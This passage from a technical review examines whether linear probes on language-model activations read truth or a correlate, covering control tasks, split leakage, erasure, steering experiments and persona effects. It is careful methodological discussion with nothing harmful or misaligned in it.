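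Poulis and colleagues found limits to this universality even among simple statements. For facts about cities, truth became readable in the early to middle layers. For sums, and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, it became readable only much later. A probe trained on facts at one layer is therefore unlikely to work on sums if the model hasn't computed the result by that layer. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the probe's direction, and sometimes made the probe work better on other factual statements.

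Armstrong and colleagues applied the contrastive direction from science questions to other benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the model's own probabilities. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible ending to a text.

| Test questions | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | +5.0 | +20.4 | +19.7 |
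| School chemistry | −4.4 | +4.9 | +8.4 |
| World history | +6.8 | +13.5 | +22.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +8.6 | +4.8 | +12.9 |
| HellaSwag | −26.7 | −11.0 | −16.7 |

The gains on world history suggest that the direction isn't specific to science. The losses on HellaSwag are weak evidence against a truth signal, because HellaSwag tests for plausible endings rather than true statements. The format also mattered, since the direction helped when Qwen and the other models scored options in the familiar layout, but using it to choose among freely written trivia answers lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%.

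The researchers also report that directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and infer that models keep separate kinds of correctness in independent subspaces. The cosines were below 0.16 in the Llama and Qwen models in the table. But each direction comes from about 50 questions and contains a lot of noise. If d is the number of entries in the activation, N the number of questions and S the reported ratio of signal to noise, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about

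1 − d/(N·S²)

For the Qwen model, d is 1,536 and S is 9.0, which gives 0.62. For the Llama model, d is 2,048 and S is 8.1, which gives 0.38. Noise therefore makes the directions look more different than they are, but noise alone probably doesn't explain cosines this low.

A probe can perform worse even on data only slightly different from its training data. Wang trained a probe on one of two sets of financial questions about company filings and tested it on the other. The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the model's own output signals. Because both sets cover the same subject, much of what the probe had learned must have been specific to the questions, the layout or the typical errors in one set.

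Partial transfer is hard to interpret because a probe can mix truth with a correlate. Suppose, in an invented example, that truth and a correlate each move a probe's average score by one standard deviation of its noise. With normally distributed noise, the AUROC would be as follows:

| Test data | Shift from truth | Shift from correlate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
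| The correlate is absent | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Truth isn't readable, but the correlate still predicts the label | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| The correlate points the wrong way | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |

A probe that scores 0.76 on new data has learned something that holds beyond its training set, but that could be entirely truth or entirely the correlate. A score of 0.50 doesn't show that the truth signal is missing, since the correlate may be cancelling it. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on affirmative statements classified almost all negated ones incorrectly, even though the general truth direction was already present and accounted for about a tenth of the relevant variance.

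Adding topics therefore helps only if the correlate changes with the topic. Negated sentences were informative because the true ones paired a city with a country it isn't in, and the researchers still knew which statements were true. For recall, the equivalent would be questions where the answer most strongly linked to the subject is wrong, as "Sydney" is for the capital of Australia.

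## Which tests tell the intended concept from a correlate?

No single test can establish that a probe reads truth. Each test rules out one way the probe could score well without reading truth, so a researcher has to run several and keep track of what else could explain the remaining score.

### How much a probe can fit

As noted earlier, a linear probe with more weights than training cases can fit even random labels, so its training accuracy proves nothing. The reason is that a binary probe on an activation with d entries has d + 1 adjustable numbers. To give the training cases any scores y₁, y₂, … one likes, one has to solve

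w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every case i. With d + 1 cases, these are d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution if the cases are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. The scores can be +1 for one label and −1 for the other, in any arrangement. Gemma 2 2B, the model in the addition experiments, has activations with 2,304 entries, and Sun and colleagues trained on 560 sums. A binary probe could therefore have fitted any labels for those sums.

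In *Intention Collapse* (2026), two probes on Mistral both had a training AUROC of 1.00. On new cases, one scored 0.86 and the other 0.57, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.79. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, both scored 0.53. Shuffling tests whether the procedure produces a good score by itself. But it also removes the relationship between the labels and every correlate, so a probe that detects fame can pass it as easily as one that detects truth.

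One can also give the probe less freedom by fitting its weights only within the k directions along which the activations vary most, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) does. This leaves k + 1 adjustable numbers and makes accidental fits less likely, but a prominent correlate may well lie in those directions.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels that a probe could still learn. Their probes read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

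| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network can also memorise most of the random ones. The network's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the probe's about how ELMo represents grammar.

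The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the higher accuracy on the first layer may come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

Adapting the idea to other probes requires deciding what a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control gave all activations from the same position a shared random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link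 between activations and labels. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were using more than position.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the reasoning behind selectivity. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R, which is how much R reduces the uncertainty about T:

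I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the average loss of an actual probe q. No probe can do better than the ideal reader, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. On this view, choosing a weaker probe for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

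Another test compares the activation with a simplified version of it, such as a fixed vector for each word, instead of using random labels. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits before using either representation, 0.39 bits given the fixed word vectors and 0.23 bits given the activations of BERT, another early language model. Context therefore reduced the uncertainty by only 0.16 bits more than the word vectors did. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than the word vectors.

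Pimentel and colleagues' argument limits what any probe can show. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. A reader with unlimited knowledge could already get the answer Canberra from the question "Capital of Australia?" A linear probe can show that the model has made the answer easy to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had precisely defined "easy to extract".

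*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer message than one that doesn't, even if both are equally accurate.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and mostly favour the same probes. A high control score is also ambiguous. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that seemed the most selective by other tests still got 74% on random tags, and the researchers question the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for such a score. A high control score is best treated as a warning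 that the probe can recognise individual items, so how the data is split matters.

### Splitting by question, template and topic

Suppose a model answers each question ten times, and all ten answers are right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half. If a researcher splits the answers into training and test sets at random, nearly every test question also appears in the training set, and a probe that only recognises questions has an AUROC near 1. If all ten answers to a question go in the same set, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that answer formats and signs of difficulty can leak in this way even when the sampled answers are worded differently.

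In paired data, a leak between the training and test sets can lower a probe's accuracy instead of raising it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used two versions of each example, one in which a passage conflicts with the model's memory and one in which it doesn't. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the training case nearest to a test case had the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping both versions of each example in the same set raised it to 56%.

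Leaks don't always change a probe's score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared both kinds of split for probes that detect corrupted versions of problems, and the AUROC differed by at most 0.003 in five models. The researchers also trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth, and the probe still worked. It therefore probably didn't memorise problems or error types, although all five types could share some trace of the corruption itself.

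The way examples are grouped in the train/test split determines what one can claim about the probe. Keeping all examples of a question on the same side of the split tests whether the probe works on new questions of the same kind. If the questions come from templates such as "Who wrote …?", testing on new wording requires holding out whole templates, and testing on new subjects requires holding out whole topics. None of these splits can rule out a correlate that the held-out groups share with the training data.

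Confidence intervals need the same grouping, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent cases. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions to compute its intervals. Its author also reports that splitting related rows at random had inflated earlier results on the same model.

### What the text alone can predict

A classifier without access to the activations shows how well correlates in the text can predict the label. The simplest version uses only prompt length, and a stronger one uses the words of the question and answer. The model's output probabilities are another necessary baseline, since obtaining them takes no extra computation.

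*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied a text baseline to six hallucination datasets. Four of them put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, and on these, word similarity alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98. The AUROC was about 0.50 on the other two, where the model wrote its own answers. The paper concludes that how the datasets were built explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection.

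The warning is justified, but the baseline isn't a fair comparison for a probe because its formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which a probe doesn't have. Two detectors with equal scores may also be using different information. A more informative test is to train a classifier on the text, add the probe's score as another input, and check whether the AUROC on new cases rises.

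Supervised probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, one of the two collections with freely written answers. On the other, RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The RAGTruth test had only about 100 cases, which gives a random error of about 0.06, so it could easily have missed a weak signal.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a different baseline, a probe that predicts one model's correctness from another model's activations. If this probe works as well as one trained on the first model's own activations, the signal probably concerns the question, such as its difficulty. If the probe on the model's own activations works better, those activations contain information specific to that model, though this could still be confidence or familiarity.

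### Removing a correlate by regression

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a correctness probe against prompt length. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for 444 tasks, and its first attempt passed the unit tests on 178 of them. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

To remove length, Di Cicco fitted a regression for each of the activation's 2,560 entries. If hⱼ is an entry and L is the number of tokens in the prompt, the regression finds the best αⱼ and βⱼ on the training data, and the new entry is

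rⱼ = hⱼ − αⱼ − βⱼL

After this procedure, called residualisation, none of the new entries correlates linearly with length in the training data, so no weighted sum of them does either. Di Cicco then trained a new probe on these entries. The table gives averages over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen using only the training part of each split.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.881 ± 0.008 |
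| Activation after removing length | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 ± 0.014 |

Three nonlinear classifiers that used only length scored at most 0.657. Length therefore explains little of the probe's success, at least in this model. The intervals are too narrow for new tasks because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is about ±0.03.

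Other correlates remain, including difficulty, because the tasks range from easy to hard and the study doesn't control for this. The study also stopped every attempt after 1,024 tokens, so a probe could predict some failures by detecting that a task needs a long program. Regression removes only linear traces of length, so if an entry rises with length up to a point and then falls, some of that pattern will remain.

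Regressing out a correlate can also add information about it to the inputs. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions of cognitive test scores after the researchers regressed age, sex and education out of the inputs. They attribute this to confound leakage, in which removing a confound leaks information about it into the data (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023, *Confound-leakage*). The risk is highest when there are many inputs and the correlate is closely tied to the label. A score that rises after removal is a warning sign, but Di Cicco's score fell.

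### Matched cases and error trials

A researcher can also choose cases in which the correlate is the same for both labels, instead of adjusting the activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) matched benchmark prompts (median length 248 characters) and prompts from ordinary users (median 113) by length. The researchers sorted the prompts into 30 bins by length and took equal numbers of each kind from every bin. Unlike linear regression, this also removes nonlinear effects of length, apart from small differences within a bin.

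Matching discards data, however. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting strength from brain scans after matching men and women on strength. Most of the strongest and weakest people have no match, so matching removes them from the classifier's data.

A natural matched pair for testing a correctness probe is a right and a wrong answer that the model gave to the same question on different runs. The topic, difficulty and fame of the subject are then identical. A probe that reads the end of the prompt can't distinguish the two runs, so only a probe that reads the answer can pass this test. Even that probe may be detecting how confident the model was on each run rather than whether the answer was correct.

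For a correct-answer probe, the main correlate is the model's own answer, so the equivalent test uses the error trials. Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score that one can use here:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the probe's accuracy on cases where the concept and the correlate disagree, and A* is the accuracy, on the same cases, of a second probe that couldn't have learned the correlate. One way to train the second probe is to use only questions where the model chose the same option, say option 2, so that its choice can't help predict the correct option. If the original probe is right on 45% of the error trials and the second probe on 75%, ψ is 0.4. Error trials alone can't test a correctness probe, because they all have the label "wrong".

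Recall is harder to match, since researchers rarely know how strongly a model associates two things. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) created such associations by further training three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. They varied how often a fact true of both people appeared with each of them. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models' answers favoured the person they had seen more often with that fact. In one model, the measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564. Researchers could test a correctness probe on these models using associations whose strength and direction had been set in training, including cases where the association points to the wrong person.

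### Erasing the correlate

Regression needs the correlate's value for every new case, whereas concept erasure needs it only for the training cases and then applies a fixed formula to the activation alone. *LEACE* (2023) proves that erasure is complete for linear classifiers, meaning that none can do better than a constant output, exactly when every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average activation. If all groups share that average, the classifier would do at least as well by giving every case the output it gives for the average activation.

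LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a correlate with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. To test a correctness probe for fame, one labels each question's subject as famous or obscure, erases that label, trains a new correctness probe on h′ and measures what is left. The retraining matters because the old weights may have relied on fame even when other weights would do without it.

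A small example shows both how this works and how it can mislead. Let t be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let f be +1 for a famous subject and −1 for an obscure one, and let the activation be (t + f, f). If t and f are unrelated, LEACE returns (t, 0), so fame is gone and correctness is intact. If their correlation is ρ, it returns

(t − ρf, 0)

The average for right answers is then 1 − ρ², compared with 1 in the unrelated case. It is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.19 at 0.9, and 0 at 1. A drop after erasure may therefore mean that the probe relied on fame, or that the erasure also removed part of the truth signal. Regression has the same problem, as did removing the source benchmark from the reasoning data.

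A score that survives erasure isn't conclusive either. LEACE protects only against linear classifiers, so a nonlinear probe may still find the correlate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can keep an informative AUROC after erasure makes the two groups' average scores equal. For example, suppose four famous subjects score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four obscure ones all score 0. Both averages are 0, but the famous subject scores higher in three quarters of the famous-obscure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

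Older methods remove a concept by repeatedly training a probe for it and deleting the probe's direction. Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. But when the concept and the task were correlated, the classifier for one text-comparison task did no better than guessing after the removal, and the classifiers for two sets of tweets fell below 60% accuracy. The concept probe had partly relied on features of the main task, so deleting its directions destroyed those features. The drop in accuracy was therefore not evidence that the classifiers had used the concept.

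Any erasure should have a control that removes the same number of random directions. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so some of a concept's apparent effect can be damage from the method.

### A worked audit

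All numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 trivia questions ten times each, with some randomness, and half the answers are right. A linear correctness probe reads the 4,096 entries of the activation at the last token of each answer. From the fourth row on, the training and test data share no questions.

| Test | Invented AUROC | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the answers | 0.90 | The probe works on answers it wasn't trained on |
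| Shuffled training labels | 0.50 | The procedure doesn't produce the score by itself |
| One random label per question, random split | 0.88 | The probe can recognise questions, so the 0.90 may be mostly memory |
| Split by question | 0.82 | Something carries over to new questions |
| Split by type of question | 0.78 | It also carries over to new types, such as from authors to rivers |
| Classifier on the text alone, same split | 0.68 | The text could account for a good part of the score |
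| Text classifier plus probe score | 0.80 | The activation adds something that this text classifier misses |
| Length removed by regression, probe retrained | 0.77 | Linear effects of length explain little |
| Fame erased with LEACE, probe retrained | 0.72 | Linear traces of fame aren't the whole signal |
| Right against wrong answers to the same question | 0.65 | The probe distinguishes answers as well as questions |
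| The same, with output probabilities matched | 0.60 | It detects something besides the confidence visible in the output |
| Only wrong answers strongly linked to the subject, against right ones | 0.52 | There is no evidence that it can reject these errors |

The third row shows the result expected from the capacity argument. The probe has 4,097 parameters and only 1,000 random labels to memorise, and a random split lets it reuse the memorised labels in the test.

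The difference between neighbouring rows doesn't measure how much each correlate contributed. For example, the comparison within questions includes only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and these may be harder for any probe. The later tests also have fewer cases. If the interval for the last row ran from 0.44 to 0.60, the probe might still have a weak ability to reject strongly associated errors.

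These results would support the conclusion that the activation contains linearly readable information about correctness beyond what the tested text features, length and output confidence explain. They would not show that the probe detects truth, or justify recommending it for catching an answer like "Sydney".

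## Does the model use the signal that the probe reads?

A correctness probe could pass every test in that audit and still read a signal that has no effect on the model's answer. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labels, separately from the model's own weights, so the model's later layers may not respond to the direction the probe reads. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation partway through a run and checking whether the answer changes.

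### Adding, removing and swapping

Let v be the probe direction, scaled to length 1, so that v · h is the activation's reading along it. There are three basic interventions:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (v · h)v

swapping: h′ = h + (v · g − v · h)v

In the last formula, g is the activation at the same position in another run. Removing sets the reading to 0, and swapping sets it to the value from the other run. Adding, often called steering, can push the reading to any value, including values the model never produces by itself.

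Suppose the later layers compute Sydney's lead over Canberra as 3 − 0.1z, where z is the reading along v and lies between −4 and 4 in ordinary runs. The lead in those runs is between 2.6 and 3.4, so the model answers "Sydney" whatever z is. Removing the direction or swapping in another run's value doesn't change the answer. Adding 40 to z brings the lead below zero and changes the answer to "Canberra", even though z never changes the answer in the unmodified model.

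The usual control is a push of the same length in a random direction. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a random push of length 40 typically changes z by only 40/64, or about 0.6, so the answer remains "Sydney". The control shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the model normally relies on the probe's direction.

Another control is to push the activation towards a wrong answer, such as Melbourne, which tests whether the repair depends on the target. A further control is to push it towards the known correct answer, which tests whether an intervention at that place can work at all. If even that fails, the researcher can't conclude anything about the probe from the failure. The researcher also has to count the correct answers that the push makes wrong.

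### Pairs that the model has never seen

Ravulapalli and Chadha used these controls to study in-context binding, the ability to keep track of which items in a prompt belong together. Their preprint, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), builds on the group's earlier experiments in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026).

Each prompt lists six or eight pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "baker: sweep" and "pilot: paint" (invented examples), followed by distracting text and a question such as "The task for baker is:". The model's answer is whichever of 25 possible action words scores highest. The researchers drew new pairs at random for every prompt, so the model couldn't have learned them in training, and "baker" by itself gives no clue to "sweep". They trained a correct-answer probe on the activation at the last token of the question.

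On trials that gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered incorrectly, the probe named the right action word 73% of the time. Guessing among eight listed words would give 12.5%. The researchers haven't released the code that generated the table containing the 73% figure, so other groups can't yet reproduce it. The probe's accuracy was lower for most other models. In the earlier study, the median over 14 models was 29% and the highest was 65%.

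In the earlier study, Ravulapalli and colleagues also ran the control that was missing from the experiment with KEY1 and KEY2. They kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that only detected which words were present, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the probe named the right word 71% of the time. The model answered only 26% of the ordinary trials correctly. If it did about as well on these questions, the probe must have named the right word on at least 61% of the questions the model got wrong.

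### The answer may still be in the output scores

It is tempting to conclude that the model's last step throws the right answer away. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample, shown here with two questions about Australia:

| Question | Correct answer | State before the last step | Score for Sydney | Score for Canberra | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city? | Sydney | 0 | 0 | −2 | Sydney |
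| Capital? | Canberra | 1 | 0 | −1 | Sydney |

The model always answers "Sydney", so it gets every question about the capital wrong. A probe on the state gives the right answer to all of those questions. But a second classifier that sees only the two output scores does equally well, because Canberra's score is −1 when Canberra is correct and −2 when it isn't. The information needed to answer correctly is therefore still in the scores, and is lost only when the model picks the highest one.

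In general, let Z be the correct answer, R the final state, S the scores and Ẑ the model's choice. Using H for uncertainty, as before, gives

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

If the two questions are equally common, these values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answer compares the two ends of the chain, the state and the choice. Testing whether the last step loses information requires comparing the state with the scores.

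Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on the final version of Pythia-1.4B. They trained one logistic classifier on the last state and another on the 25 scores, then tested both on prompts with different wording. They compared the log loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a classifier assigns to the correct answer. On the 193 trials the model got wrong, the loss was 0.007 lower for the classifier that used the scores, with an interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher, so the state had no detectable advantage.

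This result is weaker than it sounds, because both classifiers performed near chance on these errors. The one using the state got 14% right and the one using the scores got 18%, while guessing among the six listed words would get 17%. Classifiers that perform near chance can't show whether their inputs contain the same information. They had only 20 training examples per word, and the change of wording made the test harder. The researchers conclude only that a gap between a probe and the model's answer doesn't establish a bottleneck at the output.

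The correct word had the second-highest raw score in 43 of the 193 errors. The median gap between the highest score and the correct word's score was 1.6, which makes the wrong answer about five times as probable as the right one.

The probe worked better on earlier layers. At its best layer, it identified the right word in 225 (83%) of another set of 272 errors. In 147 of those 225 cases, the model gave the right word a probability below one in six. In a related test, six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. Probes recovered the right value on many of the models' errors but never did better than the models' own output scores.

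### Repairing the wrong answers

The researchers then steered the model at a layer where the probe could read the pairs. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's. They compared this with a push towards the true answer and with a random push of the same length. The table shows how many wrong answers each one repaired at three stages of Pythia-1.4B's training:

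| Training step | Wrong answers | Probe's target | True target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| 143,000 (last) | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |

At the last step, pushing toward the probe's target repaired 64% of the errors, compared with 89% for the true target and 8% for a random direction. (The paper's text also gives 66.8% for the probe's target, which would be 181 repairs. The difference may come from another way of computing the direction.) The push toward the probe's target raised accuracy on all trials from 32% to 75%, so it spoiled few correct answers. At step 8,000, it spoiled more answers than it repaired, and accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%.

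When the probe predicts the right word, its target is the true target, so the two pushes are identical. The 67 extra repairs at the last step must therefore come from errors where the probe predicted a wrong word.

These results show that the later layers respond to the direction, and that the probe's target is usually good enough to be useful. They don't show that the unmodified model uses the direction to choose its answer. Pushing toward the true target repaired 80% of the errors at step 8,000, but the best probe found the right word in only 23% of a similar set of trials, so in many cases the push probably supplied the answer instead of strengthening a signal that was already there. KAPPA's gains on multiple-choice questions have the same weakness as evidence.

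The pushes were also large. A single active concept makes up about 6% of an activation's length, by the rough estimate given earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A push of 50% would be about eight times as strong, although Pythia may well differ. The earlier study also tried pushes two and four times larger, which made little difference for Pythia-1.4B. Smaller pushes, close to the strengths the model produces by itself, would be better evidence about normal computation.

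The group also measured how much the output changes in response to a small change along the binding direction. This sensitivity was no lower on trials the model got wrong, which rules out the explanation that the model fails because its later layers become insensitive to the direction.

The repair works much less well in some other models. Of the six models in the earlier study that started below 85% accuracy, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved the least, by 4 percentage points. Even steering towards the true target repaired only 18% of its errors, so the chosen layer seems to have little influence on its answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the true target repaired 94% of errors, but steering towards the probe's target made 36% of the correct answers wrong.

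The group also put the probe's answer into the prompt as text. Restating the pair that the probe had found raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average over six models, while restating a wrong pair in the same format lowered it in all 18 runs. With real Python functions, however, this control failed, because wrong content repaired some errors in every model. In the clearest case, the repair rate was 33% with wrong content and 49% with the probe's. A researcher who had tested only the probe's content might have credited the whole 49% to the probe.

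### A direction that also controls repetition

*A Single Direction of Truth* (July 2025) claims that a single direction causally affects hallucinations. Its detector is a linear probe on the activations of an observer model, which reads a source text and a continuation that another model wrote. The probe classifies the last sentence as supported or not. In addition to the F1 scores given earlier, the paper reports 0.84 for a larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, on the stories with logical contradictions. On the news texts, the best competing method, which uses attention patterns, scored 5 to 8 points lower than the probe.

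Because the observer didn't write the text, these scores can't show that the writer's activations contained the signal, let alone that the writer used it. The researchers therefore ran a separate steering experiment in which one model was both writer and observer. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and added the probe's direction to that layer's activations once, at the start of a summary. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained unsupported claims.

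| Push | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards hallucination (+60) | 86% | below 5% |
| Strongest away from hallucination (−60) | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects the output, but it may not work by making the model track what the article supports. A summary that repeats phrases has fewer chances to add unsupported details. When the researchers ran a similar probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were full of repetition. The direction could therefore mainly distinguish repeated text from new text. The steering experiment compared the steered model with the unmodified one. Steering with a random direction of the same length would have shown how much any strong steering changes repetition and hallucination.

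The researchers say they did not establish that the direction is unique, so other directions might separate the two classes just as well. They also did not test whether the method works on claims that add information from outside the source. Most of their hallucinated sentences came from models they had instructed to write them, and these may be easier to recognise than errors models make unprompted.

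### Errors that steering doesn't fix

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with trivia questions. They trained probes to detect wrong answers in seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Just before the model began to answer, they shifted its activations along that difference by one, two or three standard deviations in either direction. None of the 42 combinations of model, size and direction of shift corrected a wrong answer.

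Detection was also modest, with the best probe for each model reaching an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five larger models, the answer's probability was a better detector than the probe. For Pythia-6.9B, the paper's table gives an AUROC of 0.761 for the answer's probability and 0.660 for the probe, a gap of 0.101, but the text gives the gap as 0.157.

Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations. The direction may accompany hallucination without helping to produce it, or a push at one layer and one position may be the wrong intervention. They say their experiments can't distinguish the two, and they suggest activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, as one way to find out.

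It would have helped here to test the code by pushing the model towards the known correct answer. Without that test, a result of exactly zero could also come from a push that was too weak or from a mistake in the code. In the binding experiments, the researchers ran such a test by adding a vector at the last layer that directly favours the correct word over the model's answer, and this repaired 99% to 100% of errors.

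Failure is also to be expected for a simpler reason: the direction that Roy and colleagues used is the same for every question, so it separates right answers from wrong ones without specifying an answer. If a model is about to name Sydney as Australia's capital, a push towards "right" doesn't favour Canberra over Melbourne or Perth. The push could help only if the model had a mechanism that responds to signs of an error by searching for another answer. The binding experiments avoided this problem by computing a new direction for each trial, pointing towards a particular word. The two results therefore don't conflict, even though both come from steering with a linear probe.

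### Playing a scholar from 1500

Role-play can change a model's answers without changing what it learned in training. For example, a model playing Aristotle may deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to study whether the role changes only the output or also the model's internal representation of what is true.

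Removing the direction is the better test of whether such a change matters. Ghosh (2026) did this with models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a preliminary report on the forum LessWrong. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true" on these statements.

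Removing the truth directions reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. If the answers depended on that shift, the removal should have undone most of the effect. Suppose the role raises the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%. A 13% reduction in the effect would lower that share only to about 57%.

Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer well from a direction that contributes little to it.

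Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and the models may also represent truth in directions that these probes didn't find.

### A cause, a copy or a by-product

The four sets of results fit together once one allows for different relationships between a probe direction and the model's answer. The table shows what each intervention should do in simple cases:

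| What the direction is | Remove it | Swap in a value from another run | Push hard along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that the later layers depend on | Answer can change | Answer can change | Answer changes |
| One of several copies that the later layers read | Little effect | Little effect | Answer changes |
| A by-product that the later layers ignore | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A direction that matters only at unusual strengths | No effect | No effect | Answer changes |

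The effect of removing a signal is hard to interpret when the model has copies of it. Suppose a model adds the readings from two copies and answers "Canberra" if the total is more than 0.5 and "Sydney" otherwise. If each reading is 1, removing either one leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses both. Removing both changes the answer to "Sydney".

The persona results best fit the explanation that the signal is a by-product, but each truth direction could also be one of several copies. Roy and colleagues' results also fit the by-product explanation, but the push may instead have failed for the other reasons given above. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, the direction may cause repetition and affect hallucination only through that repetition.

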